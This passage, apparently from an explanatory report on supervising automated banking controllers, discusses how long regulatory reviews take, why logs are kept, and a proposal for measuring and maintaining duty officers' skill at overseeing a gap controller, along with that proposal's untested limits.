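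Reviews can take years. The FCA announced its nickel investigation almost a year after the event, and the investigations it closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average. A review that started as late and lasted as long would end about four and a half years after the event. An operator that deletes its logs after a year could lose them before investigators request them.

### Proof that supervisors are still competent

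An operator may also have to show that its duty officers could supervise the controller. Because people lose skills they do not use, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring staff's baseline competence before the software takes over. Staff would then practise regularly on realistic cases, do a minimum amount of the work themselves, and requalify from time to time. The bank would keep the results, and senior managers would be accountable for them.

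For a gap controller, the baseline could be the time officers take to recognise a simulated bank failure and return to the fixed gap. Suppose that takes 6 minutes on average before the controller is installed and 11 minutes two years later. The operator would then know that its officers needed more training or a better alarm. If it did nothing and a real failure followed, the manager could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps.

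The researchers say they have not validated this proposal in a working bank. Their two simulations test other parts of the design and include no human supervisors. They do not specify how much practice is enough. An officer could pass every exercise by recognizing familiar failures and still miss a new one. Exercises that change each time and sometimes contain no fault would give better evidence. An operator could start them before it had a controller to supervise.
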